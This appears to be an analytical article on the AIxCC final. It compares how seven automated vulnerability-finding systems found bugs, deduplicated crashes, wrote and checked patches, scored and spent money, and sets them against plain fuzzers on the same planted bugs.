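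But suppose another harness, which loads a whole address book, reaches `parse_packed` by a different route, so the stack trace changes. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the company's system, Buttercup, dropped crashes whose traces it had already seen and grouped crashes with similar traces. Once it had a patch, it tested the patch against the other groups. If one patch stopped two crashes, Buttercup treated them as the same vulnerability. FuzzingBrain compared the file and line where each crash occurred. If these differed, it gave both crash reports to three models and merged them if at least two models classified them as duplicates.

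Systems could submit the same vulnerability repeatedly or mistake separate vulnerabilities for duplicates. Lacrosse recognised duplicates only by comparing fingerprints of the input files, so it treated any new file as a new finding and submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability. Other teams lost points for the second mistake on shadowsocks-libev, a program for getting around internet censorship. One of its functions contained five separate overflows on different lines, and Zhang and colleagues found that systems with coarser methods, such as grouping crashes by function, merged them.

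When a system mistook a duplicate crash for a new one, it started another expensive patch attempt and risked the penalty for surplus patches. Atlantis therefore accepted at most ten patch requests for each combination of fuzzer and sanitizer.

### Seven designs

The table uses Zhang and colleagues' data on the submitted systems and their spending in the final. "Model writes proofs" means an agent tried to construct crashing inputs itself, in addition to any help it gave the fuzzers.

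| System | General fuzzers added to the OSS-Fuzz defaults | Model writes proofs | Models | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | AFL++, LibAFL, custom | Yes | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Buttercup | None | Yes | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| RoboDuck | None | Yes | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| FuzzingBrain | None | Yes | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Artiphishell | AFL++ | Yes | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| BugBuster | AFL++ | No | $1,100 | $38,700 |
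| Lacrosse | AFL++ | No | $600 | $7,100 |

Buttercup spent more than half its money on models, while BugBuster spent less than 3%. The table can't show which approach works best because the systems differed in too many ways at once. Nobody has yet moved their techniques onto a common platform and switched them off one at a time, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive for their own study.

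**Atlantis** relied on many independent methods. Team Atlanta kept any technique that found something the others missed, expecting different methods to fail in different places. The system had one bug-finding module for C, one for Java and a third, Multilang, for both. The Java module concentrated on *sinks*, functions that become dangerous when outside data reaches them, such as those that run a system command. Each challenge had its own manager and machines, so a failure on one project would not stop work on the rest.

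By Kim and colleagues' count, Multilang produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic check, the C module 18 and the Java module 15. The logs don't show where the remaining one came from. These numbers are only a rough guide, since some logs are missing and several proofs may concern the same vulnerability. Multilang also had twice the model budget of either specialised module. On the Java projects, though, the Java module produced 15 valid proofs and Multilang 8, which gives some support to keeping both.

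**Buttercup** followed a fixed workflow of small steps set by Trail of Bits and used a language model only where conventional tools did badly. According to Trail of Bits, the models' tasks in the search were to write starting inputs for a harness, reach a particular function, and find and prove vulnerabilities independently. The standard fuzzers ran in short sessions on one harness after another, and their results went into a shared collection with the models' inputs.

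Buttercup's team believed that mid-tier models would be good enough with the problem divided up this way, and it avoided expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Kim and colleagues report that Buttercup used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which were current in mid-2025. Buttercup sent its models about three times as much text as Atlantis did, but its model costs were lower.

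**RoboDuck**, Theori's system, turned static analysis warnings, possible bugs suggested by a model and fuzzer crashes into written descriptions of bug candidates. Agents then wrote proofs and patches in parallel from the same description. Fuzzing was a backup. Theori's team knew the traditional methods well from the Cyber Grand Challenge, but it expected a system built on models to improve whenever the models did. To write proofs, RoboDuck ran Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 at the same time and stopped the other two as soon as one succeeded.

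Five of the seven systems had agents that wrote proofs of vulnerability directly, according to Zhang and colleagues, and FuzzingBrain relied on them even more heavily than Theori's RoboDuck did. Theori was therefore wrong to write, on the day of the awards, that no other team had chosen this approach. RoboDuck differed from the other systems in giving more of the surrounding work to separate agents, from filtering reports to debugging failed inputs.

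**FuzzingBrain** had a simple architecture and 23 strategies for prompting models, ten for proving vulnerabilities and 13 for patching them. Each strategy was a separate Python script, and the system ran them in parallel on about 100 machines. It used Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all available by mid-2025. Trail of Bits estimated from an interview with the team that about 90% of the system's proofs came directly from models. AI tools also wrote over 90% of the system's code.

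Artiphishell covered the widest range of techniques. Shellphish built 53 components and a platform that started them when needed and passed results between them. The components included Grammar Guy, the progress hints, agents that wrote proofs, and Java sanitizers that the team had loosened to guide the fuzzers towards real vulnerabilities.

**BugBuster** relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis, and used models in the search only for secondary tasks such as writing starting inputs. A scheduler divided time among the fuzzers, using reinforcement learning to adjust its choices based on how well earlier ones had worked. The team usually simplified techniques it borrowed from academic research to make them more reliable.

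**Lacrosse** coordinated several hundred fuzzing agents with a task distributor written in Lisp. It queried several models in parallel or kept some as backups in case others failed. The models also searched the code for possible bugs, but Lacrosse sent these directly to its patch-writing component without trying to build crashing inputs from them.

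## How the systems write patches and check reports

All seven systems wrote patches by trial and error. A language model proposed a change, then the system built the changed project and ran the crashing input again. If this failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Before submitting a patch that passed, the system checked whether it duplicated an earlier one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the average time to patch as 45 minutes.

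### The patch loop

The systems usually started a patch from a sanitizer's crash report, which gives the line where the program stopped. The mistake may be somewhere else. For example, if a program frees memory too early, it crashes only later, when other code uses that memory. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell therefore searched for the cause in a separate step before any agent wrote a patch. Several proofs of the same flaw help with this search, because the right explanation has to account for all of them. Buttercup's analysis used up to 15 proofs and RoboDuck's up to three.

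In every system, the model that wrote the patch received the crash report, tools for searching the source code, and the results of earlier failed patches. Zhang and colleagues report that Atlantis and Artiphishell also gave the model a debugger, while RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain gave it coverage data. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Lacrosse included the bytes of the proof. FuzzingBrain and BugBuster added notes on more than 40 types of weakness.

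A Java program that runs for too long typically produces no stack trace, so Atlantis ran it again and recorded 30 snapshots of the functions it was executing. If the program was stuck in a loop, the snapshots could show where.

The model also has to write its change in a form that a program can apply, and patch files have a strict format that is easy to get wrong. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Buttercup gave the model pieces of code labelled with file and line numbers, and the model returned the old and new code for each piece it changed.

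Every system then checked that the project still built and that the proof no longer crashed it. All except BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. To save time, some systems replayed only one proof during the loop and more before submission (at most five for FuzzingBrain).

A patch that passes these checks is called *plausible*, a weaker standard than semantically correct. In one Java project, malformed data crashed a function that reads JSON, a common text format. Atlantis's patch caught the error and returned nothing, which stopped the crash but left the faulty parsing code unchanged. To detect patches like this, Atlantis and Artiphishell also asked a model whether a patch dealt with the cause.

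Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. This could expose an incomplete fix, such as the earlier patch that rejects only names over 150 bytes.

Each attempt requires a new build, which limits how many patches a system can try. Team Atlanta found that checking one patch for the web server nginx could take more than ten minutes, and says this is why it used so few agents. Atlantis and Artiphishell saved the results of earlier builds to speed up later ones. Even so, Atlantis failed to patch one Wireshark vulnerability that one of its agents could fix in the laboratory. The system allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

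The same loop is still in use. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes an agent that runs for up to 150 turns, building the project, replaying the crash and running the tests after each edit.

### An ensemble, a team or a single agent

Atlantis used eight patch agents, six of its own and two open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinator shared the work among four workers. When a crash arrived, the coordinator first tried the patches it already had. If none of them stopped the crash, it sent the crash to the workers, each of which ran its agents one after another until one produced a plausible patch. The coordinator accepted the first plausible patch it received. Before submitting the patch, it reran the tests and checked that the patch changed only source code and not the harnesses.

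Taking the first patch is simple and earns more points for speed, but it favours fast agents even when their patches are poor. During development, some agents quickly produced patches that deleted a function or made it return early, and these could pass if a project had few tests. The team therefore gave priority to the agents that had most often produced correct patches. It also made sure that agents running at the same time used models from different companies, so that one company's rate limit would not stop them all.

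The agents used different methods as well as different models. MultiRetrieval alternated between looking up code and trying patches, but it sometimes filled its context window before it found a fix. Prism therefore split this work among groups of agents.

Vincent was developed after earlier agents failed to fix an nginx bug correctly. A request with three copies of the same header made the server free the same memory twice. The earlier agents cleared the pointer to that memory, but a correct patch had to make the server reject the malformed request. Vincent first had the model write down rules that the project's code follows, including how it responds to invalid headers, and then write a patch that followed them.

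Kim, Min and colleagues tested whether a mixture of agents works better than repeated runs of one. They gave each of five agents five tries at each of 92 planted vulnerabilities released after the final. The best two agents each produced plausible patches for 84 vulnerabilities, and the weakest for 72. Together, the five agents produced plausible patches for 87, only three more than either of the best two alone.

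The team's technical report describes a smaller test, on 22 bugs in C projects, in which weaker agents did help. MultiRetrieval fixed 20. Aider, a much simpler agent, fixed one of the other two, and two agents that had done poorly overall fixed the last one.

The ensemble may have been more valuable as a backup when individual agents failed. In the final, an agent called Martian failed when a code-navigation tool didn't start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes hit rate limits, but the other agents kept producing patches. The coordinator had no backup, so when a broken file link in the project systemd stopped it during setup, Atlantis wrote no patches for three vulnerabilities it had already proved. Across the final, Atlantis produced 42 plausible patches, and the organisers accepted 31 of them.

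The PatchIsland paper also compares PatchIsland with RoboDuck and Buttercup on the 92 vulnerabilities. It reports 84 plausible patches for PatchIsland, 57 for one rival and 16 for the other, but is inconsistent about which rival produced which number. The team tested the rivals' patching components separately from the rest of their systems, which may have put the rivals at a disadvantage.

Buttercup and RoboDuck both split patch writing among agents with separate roles. Zhang and colleagues describe four agents in Buttercup: one analysed the cause of the bug, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the code, and a fourth studied any failure and advised on the next attempt. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) gives the total as seven. Ordinary software largely set the order in which the agents worked, and models mainly decided what to do after an error.

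RoboDuck gave more of the work to its main patching agent, which wrote the patches and sent questions about the code to a second agent, as in the search for proofs.

FuzzingBrain and BugBuster each used one basic agent and varied its instructions. FuzzingBrain's strategies gave the model different amounts of code and different advice. BugBuster tried 16 combinations of prompt contents and *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Some of its prompts included earlier failed patches. Varying one agent takes much less work than building eight separate ones, but a fault in the shared agent affects every variant. Lacrosse also used a single agent, starting with cheap models and moving to more expensive ones if those failed.

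The results of the final are not enough to determine which design writes the best patches. Each system could patch only the flaws it had found or suspected, and BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

### One patch for each cause

Suppose the address-card program also prints birthdays. It looks up the month in a table of twelve names but never checks the month number. The version with packed names still has its overflow, and the fuzzers find five crashes:

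1. A packed name with 200 copies of the letter A.
2. A packed name with 90 copies of the letter B.
3. A birthday in month 13.
4. A packed name with 40 copies of A followed by 40 of B.
5. A birthday in month 200.

Crashes 1, 2 and 4 come from the name overflow, and crashes 3 and 5 from the missing month check. A system that submits a patch for every crash will submit five patches for two vulnerabilities and risk a penalty for the surplus. Four systems avoided this by testing patches against all the crashes they knew about and looking for the smallest set of patches that stopped every one. Suppose the system has written three patches:

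| Patch | Crashes it stops |
|---|---|
| P: reject any single run of more than 64 letters | 1, 2 |
| Q: reject any month number outside 1 to 12 | 3, 5 |
| R: reject any name whose total length exceeds 64 | 1, 2, 4 |

P misses crash 4 because both 40-letter runs are short enough to pass. Q and R together stop all five crashes, so they are the smallest set.

Atlantis would reach this result one crash at a time. Crash 1 leads to P, which also stops crash 2, so crash 2 needs no patch of its own. Crash 3 leads to Q. Crash 4 still occurs with both patches applied, so an agent writes R. The coordinator tests R on the earlier crashes, finds that it stops every crash that P stops, and merges the two. Q already stops crash 5.

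By that point, though, Atlantis would have submitted P, because it sent each new patch immediately. Artiphishell waited at least an hour and prioritized the patches that stopped the most crashes. If all five crashes arrived within that hour, it could submit just Q and R. In a six-hour delta scan, the wait would take half a point off each patch's score. Buttercup also recalculated its set after each new proof, while BugBuster did so once an hour.

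Kim and colleagues report that Atlantis's patching component received 117 proofs in the final. It discarded most of them as duplicates before any agent started work, leaving 47, and removed two more after comparing the finished patches.

The method depends on the quality of the patches. A patch that made the program reject every file would stop all five crashes, and the smallest set would contain only that patch. The project's tests would probably catch such a crude patch, but they might miss one that disables a rarely used feature.

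The count also depends on what counts as a single cause. In shadowsocks-libev, a function that reads JSON checked for one character too few before reading each of the words "true", "false" and "null", so it could read past the end of the input. Atlantis had a proof only for "true", but its patch corrected all three checks. The organisers had counted these as three vulnerabilities.

### Patching without a proof

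RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. For example, a missing length check may be obvious in the source code even if only correctly encrypted input can reach it. The rules made this worthwhile because a patch could score without a proof of the flaw from the same system.

Without a crash to replay, most of the usual checks are useless. The system can't test whether the flaw exists or whether the patch removes it, and the project can still build and pass its tests after a change to code that was never faulty.

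All three teams limited the number of these patches per challenge and held them back to give the system time to find a proof and write a tested patch instead. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its patches with proofs had been doing. In a six-hour delta scan, that wait reduced the most a patch could earn from 6 points to about 5.6. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, when a patch could earn at most 4.5 points. It also asked a model to judge the patch and fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline, when the maximum was 3.25 points.

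Team Atlanta credits Theori's RoboDuck with three correct patches written without proofs. These patches could have earned at most about 17 points, not counting bundles. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty, but it's unclear how much of that came from patching without proofs. Zhang and colleagues trace most of its invalid submissions to bursts on a few challenges and suspect that it failed to remove duplicates among patches written in parallel. Atlantis could also write patches without proofs, but Team Atlanta switched this off after a long debate and tests on its own benchmark.

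### Judging reports and linking submissions

The teams took three approaches to judging the 13 SARIF reports, of which eight were valid.

Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain looked for a proof that matched the report and judged the report valid if they found one. If they didn't, Atlantis and Buttercup gave no answer, while FuzzingBrain asked a model but submitted its verdict only if it was "valid". None of the three could reject an invalid report, because failing to find a crash doesn't show that there is no flaw.

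The systems also could not safely reject a report just because no harness seemed to reach the code. When Kim and colleagues tested Atlantis's static analysis on 57 Java vulnerabilities that harnesses were known to reach, it found a route to only 45.

Matching a report to a proof also takes more than comparing line numbers, because two flaws may be in the same function. Atlantis gave a model the report, the crash log, any patch and the relevant code, and asked whether the report and the proof concerned the same flaw. On the team's own benchmark, with both a crash and a patch available, the model recognised 53 of 58 true matches and accepted 4 of 234 false ones.

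RoboDuck compared each report with its list of bug candidates. If nothing matched, it judged the report invalid, but later changed its answer if new evidence appeared. Each change lowered its accuracy because the earlier answer counted as an error.

Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse had a model judge the report directly, so they could either accept or reject it. BugBuster looked for a matching proof only if the model was unsure.

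| System | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Matching proof or patch | 6 right, 2 wrong |
| Buttercup | Matching proof | 1 right |
| FuzzingBrain | Matching proof, then a model | 7 right, at most 1 wrong |
| RoboDuck | List of bug candidates | 62.5% accuracy |
| Artiphishell | Model's judgement | 9 of 13 right |
| BugBuster | Model's judgement, then a matching proof | 10 of 13 right |
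| Lacrosse | Model's judgement | No answers submitted |

In both of its errors, Atlantis matched an invalid report to an unrelated proof. Zhang and colleagues give FuzzingBrain's accuracy as 100% in one place and 87.5% in another.

Artiphishell and BugBuster covered more reports but made more mistakes, three or four each. Calling every report valid would have given eight correct answers, only one or two fewer than their models got. With just 13 reports, that difference could easily be due to chance.

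Bundles caused much less trouble, with 91 of 99 correct, because a patch written from a proof is already matched to it. Seven of the eight errors came from failed patches, and only one from linking submissions that didn't belong together.

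## What the final round found and fixed among the planted bugs

Together, the seven systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers knew about and patched 43 (68%). DARPA describes all 63 as synthetic, although a few were real flaws. The totals exclude other real vulnerabilities that the systems found. DARPA put the number of these at 18, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* later put it at 27.

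Many accounts give lower percentages for the same result. Carney's slides at the award ceremony listed a total of 70 planted vulnerabilities, which made the shares 77% and 61%. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives both numbers. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) gives only the 77% and seems to apply it to the 43 patched bugs.

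DARPA later corrected the number of planted bugs in its announcement from 70 to 63, after the competition's administrator reviewed the list again. The number found stayed at 54, so the number missed fell from 16 to nine. DARPA's note does not explain why the total changed. DARPA's September 2025 podcast and the PatchIsland paper that Kim and colleagues published in January 2026 use the old total.

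The corrected announcement wrongly gives 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". That is the share of all 63 planted bugs, whereas the 43 patched bugs are 80% of the 54 identified. Even the 80% assumes that at least one system had proved each patched bug, which the rules didn't require, since the organisers could test a patch with a proof of their own.

### What each system found by itself

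A vulnerability counts towards the 86% if any one of the seven systems found it. A developer who runs only one system should expect it to find a smaller share. Zhang and colleagues list how many proofs and patches each team submitted, excluding duplicates, and what share were correct. Multiplying the two gives the numbers in this table.

| System | Correct proofs | As a share of 63 | Correct patches | As a share of 63 |
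|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | 68% | 31 | 49% |
| BugBuster | 41 | 65% | 3 | 5% |
| RoboDuck | 34 | 54% | 20 | 32% |
| Buttercup | 28 | 44% | 19 | 30% |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 44% | 14 | 22% |
| Artiphishell | 28 | 44% | 11 | 17% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |

The percentages are upper limits because the counts include real vulnerabilities as well as planted ones. Team Atlanta credits Atlantis with six real bugs, one of them from the semifinal. If the other five are among its 43 proofs, Atlantis found 38 of the 63 planted bugs, or 60%. Trail of Bits (2025) gives the same totals for Buttercup, 28 found and 19 patched, and says at least one of the 28 was real.

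The best single system found around 60% of the known vulnerabilities and patched at most half. That is a good result for a program running alone, but well below the 86% that all the teams found together.

The seven systems found many of the same bugs. Together they produced 203 correct proofs for 54 planted vulnerabilities and roughly 20 to 30 real ones, so two or three systems found each bug on average. Taesoo Kim told The Record that a combination of all the teams' agents would perform far better than any one of them, and the gap between 43 and 54 partly supports this. But part of the gap may be luck, since seven runs of Atlantis would probably also have found more than one run did. Because each system ran only once, the results can't separate the benefit of different designs from that of more attempts.

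### The comparison with the semifinal

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The average time to patch fell from two hours in that round to 45 minutes in the final. DARPA presents the two rounds' numbers side by side as a measure of how far the technology advanced in a year.

The systems surely improved between the semifinal and the final, but almost everything else changed too. lkmidas recalls that the semifinal lasted one day, with about four hours for each codebase, and that budgets were hundreds of times smaller than in the final. The 42-b3yond-6ug team ran its whole system on three machines. The semifinal also lacked the final's rehearsals and standard build format.

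The targets also changed between the semifinal and the final. The semifinal used the web server nginx, the database SQLite, the Java projects Jenkins and Tika, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (Trail of Bits, 2024). Only one team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found a bug in the kernel, according to lkmidas. The organisers dropped the kernel from the final, which would have raised the percentages even if no system had improved.

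A team no longer had to prove a flaw itself to score for patching it. The finalists could also use models that hadn't existed a year earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Better models do make such systems more capable, but that isn't evidence that the teams' designs improved.

The semifinal, however, had far more teams. Trail of Bits counted 39, so the 37% pools the findings of many more systems than the 86% does. Other things being equal, more attempts at each bug should have made the semifinal total higher.

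The increase in patching, from 25% to 68% of all planted bugs, came mostly from finding more bugs. Of the bugs they found, the systems patched 15 of 22 in the semifinal (68%) and 43 of 54 in the final (80%). If that rate had stayed at 68%, they would still have patched about 58% of all planted bugs in the final. Patching a larger share of the bugs they found therefore added only about ten percentage points.

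A cleaner test would run a semifinal system and its successor on the same tasks with the same models. Trail of Bits has published both versions of Buttercup, so someone could do this for at least one team.

### Where the points came from

The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues and already include the penalty for inaccurate submissions.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total | Penalty included |
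|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | −0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | −0.6 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | −16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | −13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | −0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | −0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | −1.1 |

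Team Atlanta finished 173 points ahead of Trail of Bits. Patches accounted for 70 points of that lead, bundles for 71, and proofs for only 27. Each working patch also raised the value of its bundle. Teams' scores were much closer for discovery alone. Excluding Lacrosse, the best team scored less than twice as much for proofs as the worst.

The result for 42-b3yond-6ug shows how much the total depended on patching. Its system, BugBuster, had the second-highest score for proofs and found almost as many bugs as the winner, without using models to write proofs, but it finished sixth because of the bug in its submission code. With Buttercup's scores for patches and bundles, its total would have been about 246, enough for second place. There is no way to know whether its patches would have been that good.

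Java projects accounted for 37% of the known vulnerabilities and 34% of all points. That fits DARPA's statement that the systems did about equally well in C and Java, though the points also include real bugs. Theori was the only team to score more in Java (106.3) than in C (104.4).

### Six days without an operator

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability, meaning whether a system kept working. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the round. The other two prize winners, Buttercup and RoboDuck, did well at first, but Buttercup largely stopped scoring after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth. Lacrosse contributed only in the early phases.

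The third phase included a full scan of Wireshark, the largest project in the contest. One build of Wireshark with its 47 harnesses takes up about 21 GB. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the compiled files needed about 1 TB of disk space, roughly enough for a separate copy of the build for each harness. A system that doesn't manage its disks carefully can crash under that load, which they consider the most likely reason Buttercup and RoboDuck stalled.

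A second problem may have been that RoboDuck failed to shut down old work. Its records show language models still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. These explanations are informed guesses, because each team chose which records to send to the organisers.

The cause is clearer for Lacrosse. The machine that assigned work to all the others ran out of memory and could not recover, and the system did nothing after that. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of how well Lacrosse's methods find bugs.

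If Buttercup stalled after the third phase, it lost at most 123 points, less than the 173 by which it trailed Atlantis. According to Zhang and colleagues' list of release times, the organisers released 47 of the 63 vulnerabilities in the first two phases, seven in the third and nine after that. A vulnerability earns at most 12 points for a proof, a patch and a bundle linking them, so the last nine were worth at most 108. The SARIF reports in the later phases could have added up to 15, and nobody found any more real bugs in those phases.

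The remaining 50 points or more must have another explanation. Some may also come from instability, since six of the seven vulnerabilities in the third phase were in Wireshark, and Team Atlanta reports that Atlantis did well there while other teams struggled. But Atlantis was probably also better at finding and patching bugs while both systems were running. Several members of Team Atlanta co-wrote the study, and its emphasis on stability, if anything, plays down their own system's techniques.

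Atlantis did no useful work on any of the challenges from the office-document library POI, which contained seven known vulnerabilities, although it kept sending the organisers the routine signals that show a system is running. Shellphish reported several faults in Artiphishell, including an incorrect language-model budget setting, which may explain why it spent so little on models.

Team Atlanta also caught a mistake that could have caused a much worse failure. To avoid changing test code, Atlantis didn't patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. This rule had worked on every earlier project, but a last test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of each project, which would have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. The team fixed the rule in time. It later found that the projects in the final didn't have such names, so the mistake would have done no harm.

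This kind of fault is hard to test for because a full test takes days. lkmidas, who did most of the testing for BugBuster, recalls that the team usually restarted its tests whenever someone added a feature, so the system rarely ran for long. A fault that appears only on the third day would seldom have shown up.

Most of these failures, such as full disks, a machine that ran out of memory, and a wrong setting, had little to do with artificial intelligence or security. An engineer checking the systems once or twice a day could probably have fixed several of them in minutes, so the scores may understate what the same systems would do with occasional supervision. Carney said on the DARPA podcast that the scoreboard was accurate for the contest but "not an accurate representation of their potential".

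The failures matter a great deal for fully unattended use, though. If a system scans thousands of projects and reports nothing for one of them, that project may have no bugs the system can find, or the system may have failed unnoticed. Atlantis's signals during the POI challenges looked like those of a working system. To trust a clean result, an operator would need independent evidence that the search took place, such as a record of how much code the fuzzers reached.

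### How wrong submissions cost Theori second place

Before the accuracy penalty, Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points to the penalty and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. The second-place prize was $1.5 million larger than the third-place prize.

Excluding duplicates, 20 of RoboDuck's 63 patches and 34 of its 55 proofs were correct. FuzzingBrain got 14 of its 60 patches right and lost 13.5 points. Most of both teams' errors came in bursts on a few challenges. By comparison, Atlantis got 31 of its 37 patches and all 43 of its proofs right.

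DARPA applied the accuracy penalty to each challenge separately, which limited the points Theori lost from these bursts. Carney's slides give RoboDuck an overall accuracy of 44.4%. Team Atlanta put this into the scoring formula and got a multiplier of 0.9044, which would have taken almost 22 points off Theori's score if DARPA had applied it to the whole round.

Trail of Bits expected to find that its accuracy in linking proofs to patches had decided second place, and the detailed scores support this. Even after the penalty, Theori was slightly ahead on proofs and patches and had more points for SARIF reports, but Trail of Bits scored 15.3 points more on bundles. All 19 of Buttercup's bundles were correct, as were 17 of RoboDuck's 19.

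The 8.7 points between second and third place are fewer than a system could earn by promptly proving, patching and bundling one more vulnerability. Each system ran only once, so those two places could easily have been swapped. Team Atlanta's lead was worth more than 14 such vulnerabilities, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What the results cost

The seven teams spent about $359,000 in the final, according to Carney's slides. Of this, $82,000 went on language models, which handled 1.9 million requests, and the rest on cloud computing. That works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted vulnerabilities found, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched.

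These averages are high partly because the teams paid to find the same bugs several times. They also include the cost of searching projects with no known vulnerabilities and of finding real bugs, so they overstate the cost of finding the planted ones.

DARPA prefers a much lower number, about $152, and has described it in three ways. The announcement calls it the average cost "per competition task", while Kathleen Fisher called it the cost "per successful task" on the podcast. Carney's slides call it the cost of a "task success", followed by the words "PoV, Patch, SARIF, or a Bundle".

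The first description doesn't fit the other figures. There were 53 challenges and seven teams, so if a task was one team's work on one challenge, the average cost was about $970.

Spending of $359,000 at $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues yield only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates: 203 proofs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and just under 40 judgements on SARIF reports. At that count, each success cost about $830.

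DARPA does not define "success" in the announcement, the slides or the podcast. Duplicate proofs could account for most of the difference. Lacrosse submitted over 1,200 proofs of one vulnerability, and Atlantis had 118 proofs that passed the automatic check, of which only 43 were distinct. Adding these duplicates to the 430 brings the total to about 1,700, and the other five teams could plausibly have submitted the rest. If DARPA counted duplicates, about half of the "successes" were Lacrosse's repeated proofs of one bug.

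Either way, $152 is not the cost of finding a vulnerability, or of finding and fixing one. DARPA compares it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty normally pays for one distinct flaw that the company has accepted as real, so the closest equivalent here is the cost of a distinct proof, which the next table gives for each system.

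| System | Total spent | Points per $1,000 | Cost per correct proof | Cost per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | $31,800 | 6.6 | $940 | $1,590 |
| Buttercup | $39,600 | 5.5 | $1,410 | $2,080 |
| Atlantis | $103,300 | 3.8 | $2,400 | $3,330 |
| BugBuster | $39,800 | 2.6 | $970 | $13,270 |
| Artiphishell | $57,800 | 2.4 | $2,060 | $5,250 |
| FuzzingBrain | $75,400 | 2.0 | $2,690 | $5,390 |
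| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1.2 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

The last two columns each divide a system's entire spending by its results, so their costs shouldn't be added together. RoboDuck spent $31,800 in total to produce 34 proofs, 20 patches, and its bundles and SARIF judgements.

By these numbers, RoboDuck was the most economical system, followed by Buttercup. Atlantis, the winner, spent more than three times as much as RoboDuck for less than twice the points. But the comparison probably favors systems that stalled. Three quarters of the known vulnerabilities arrived in the first two phases, so a system that searched to the end kept spending money when there was less left to find. A maintainer who wants to miss as few bugs as possible might still prefer Atlantis.

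BugBuster's row shows how much a system's cost ranking depends on the measure. It was nearly as cheap as RoboDuck per proof but the most expensive of all per patch, mainly because of its submission bug.

The two top teams spent the most on language models, which led Trail of Bits to conclude that the models were "money well-spent". Zhang and colleagues found that ranking the teams by model spending gives the final ranking, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places. Spending on cloud machines shows no such pattern. Trail of Bits came second despite spending less on them than any team except Lacrosse.

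The results don't show that spending more on models makes a system win. There were only seven teams, and a system that keeps running also keeps sending requests to models, so success can lead to spending as well as result from it. BugBuster spent just $1,100 on models and found more bugs than any system except Atlantis. It ranked low because of a fault that a larger model budget wouldn't have fixed.

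These figures cover only the machines and models used during the final. They exclude the work of preparing projects and harnesses, the time people spent checking the results, and the cost of building the systems, including DARPA's $2 million for each finalist. Spreading that development cost over 54 bugs makes little sense, because the systems are now public and anyone can reuse them. For a project that already has working harnesses, the running cost is modest. Even Atlantis, the most expensive system, averaged about $1,950 per challenge.

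## What an ordinary fuzzer finds among the same bugs

All seven systems ran standard fuzzers alongside their language models, so the 54 planted bugs they found don't show how much the models contributed. After the final, Zhang and colleagues investigated this by running fuzzers without any language model on the same 63 known vulnerabilities, and they published the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

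Each harness that led to a known vulnerability got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and the fuzzers on those cores shared the inputs they found. The researchers did this three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it. The experiment took 8,906 CPU-hours (a CPU-hour is one core working for one hour).

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers found it | 30 | 4 | 34 |
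| Only the competing systems found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All known vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 bugs (54%). This fits DARPA's count of 54 bugs found by the competing systems, which must consist of 32 that the fuzzers also found and 22 that they missed. None of the seven systems found the other nine bugs, which include two that the fuzzers found and seven that the fuzzers also missed.

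Only Atlantis and BugBuster submitted more than 34 correct proofs in the final, and their totals included both real and planted vulnerabilities. The comparison favors the fuzzers, which had three attempts and didn't have to run unattended for six days. Even so, a free tool developed before anyone used language models for this work could find well over half of what the seven systems found together.

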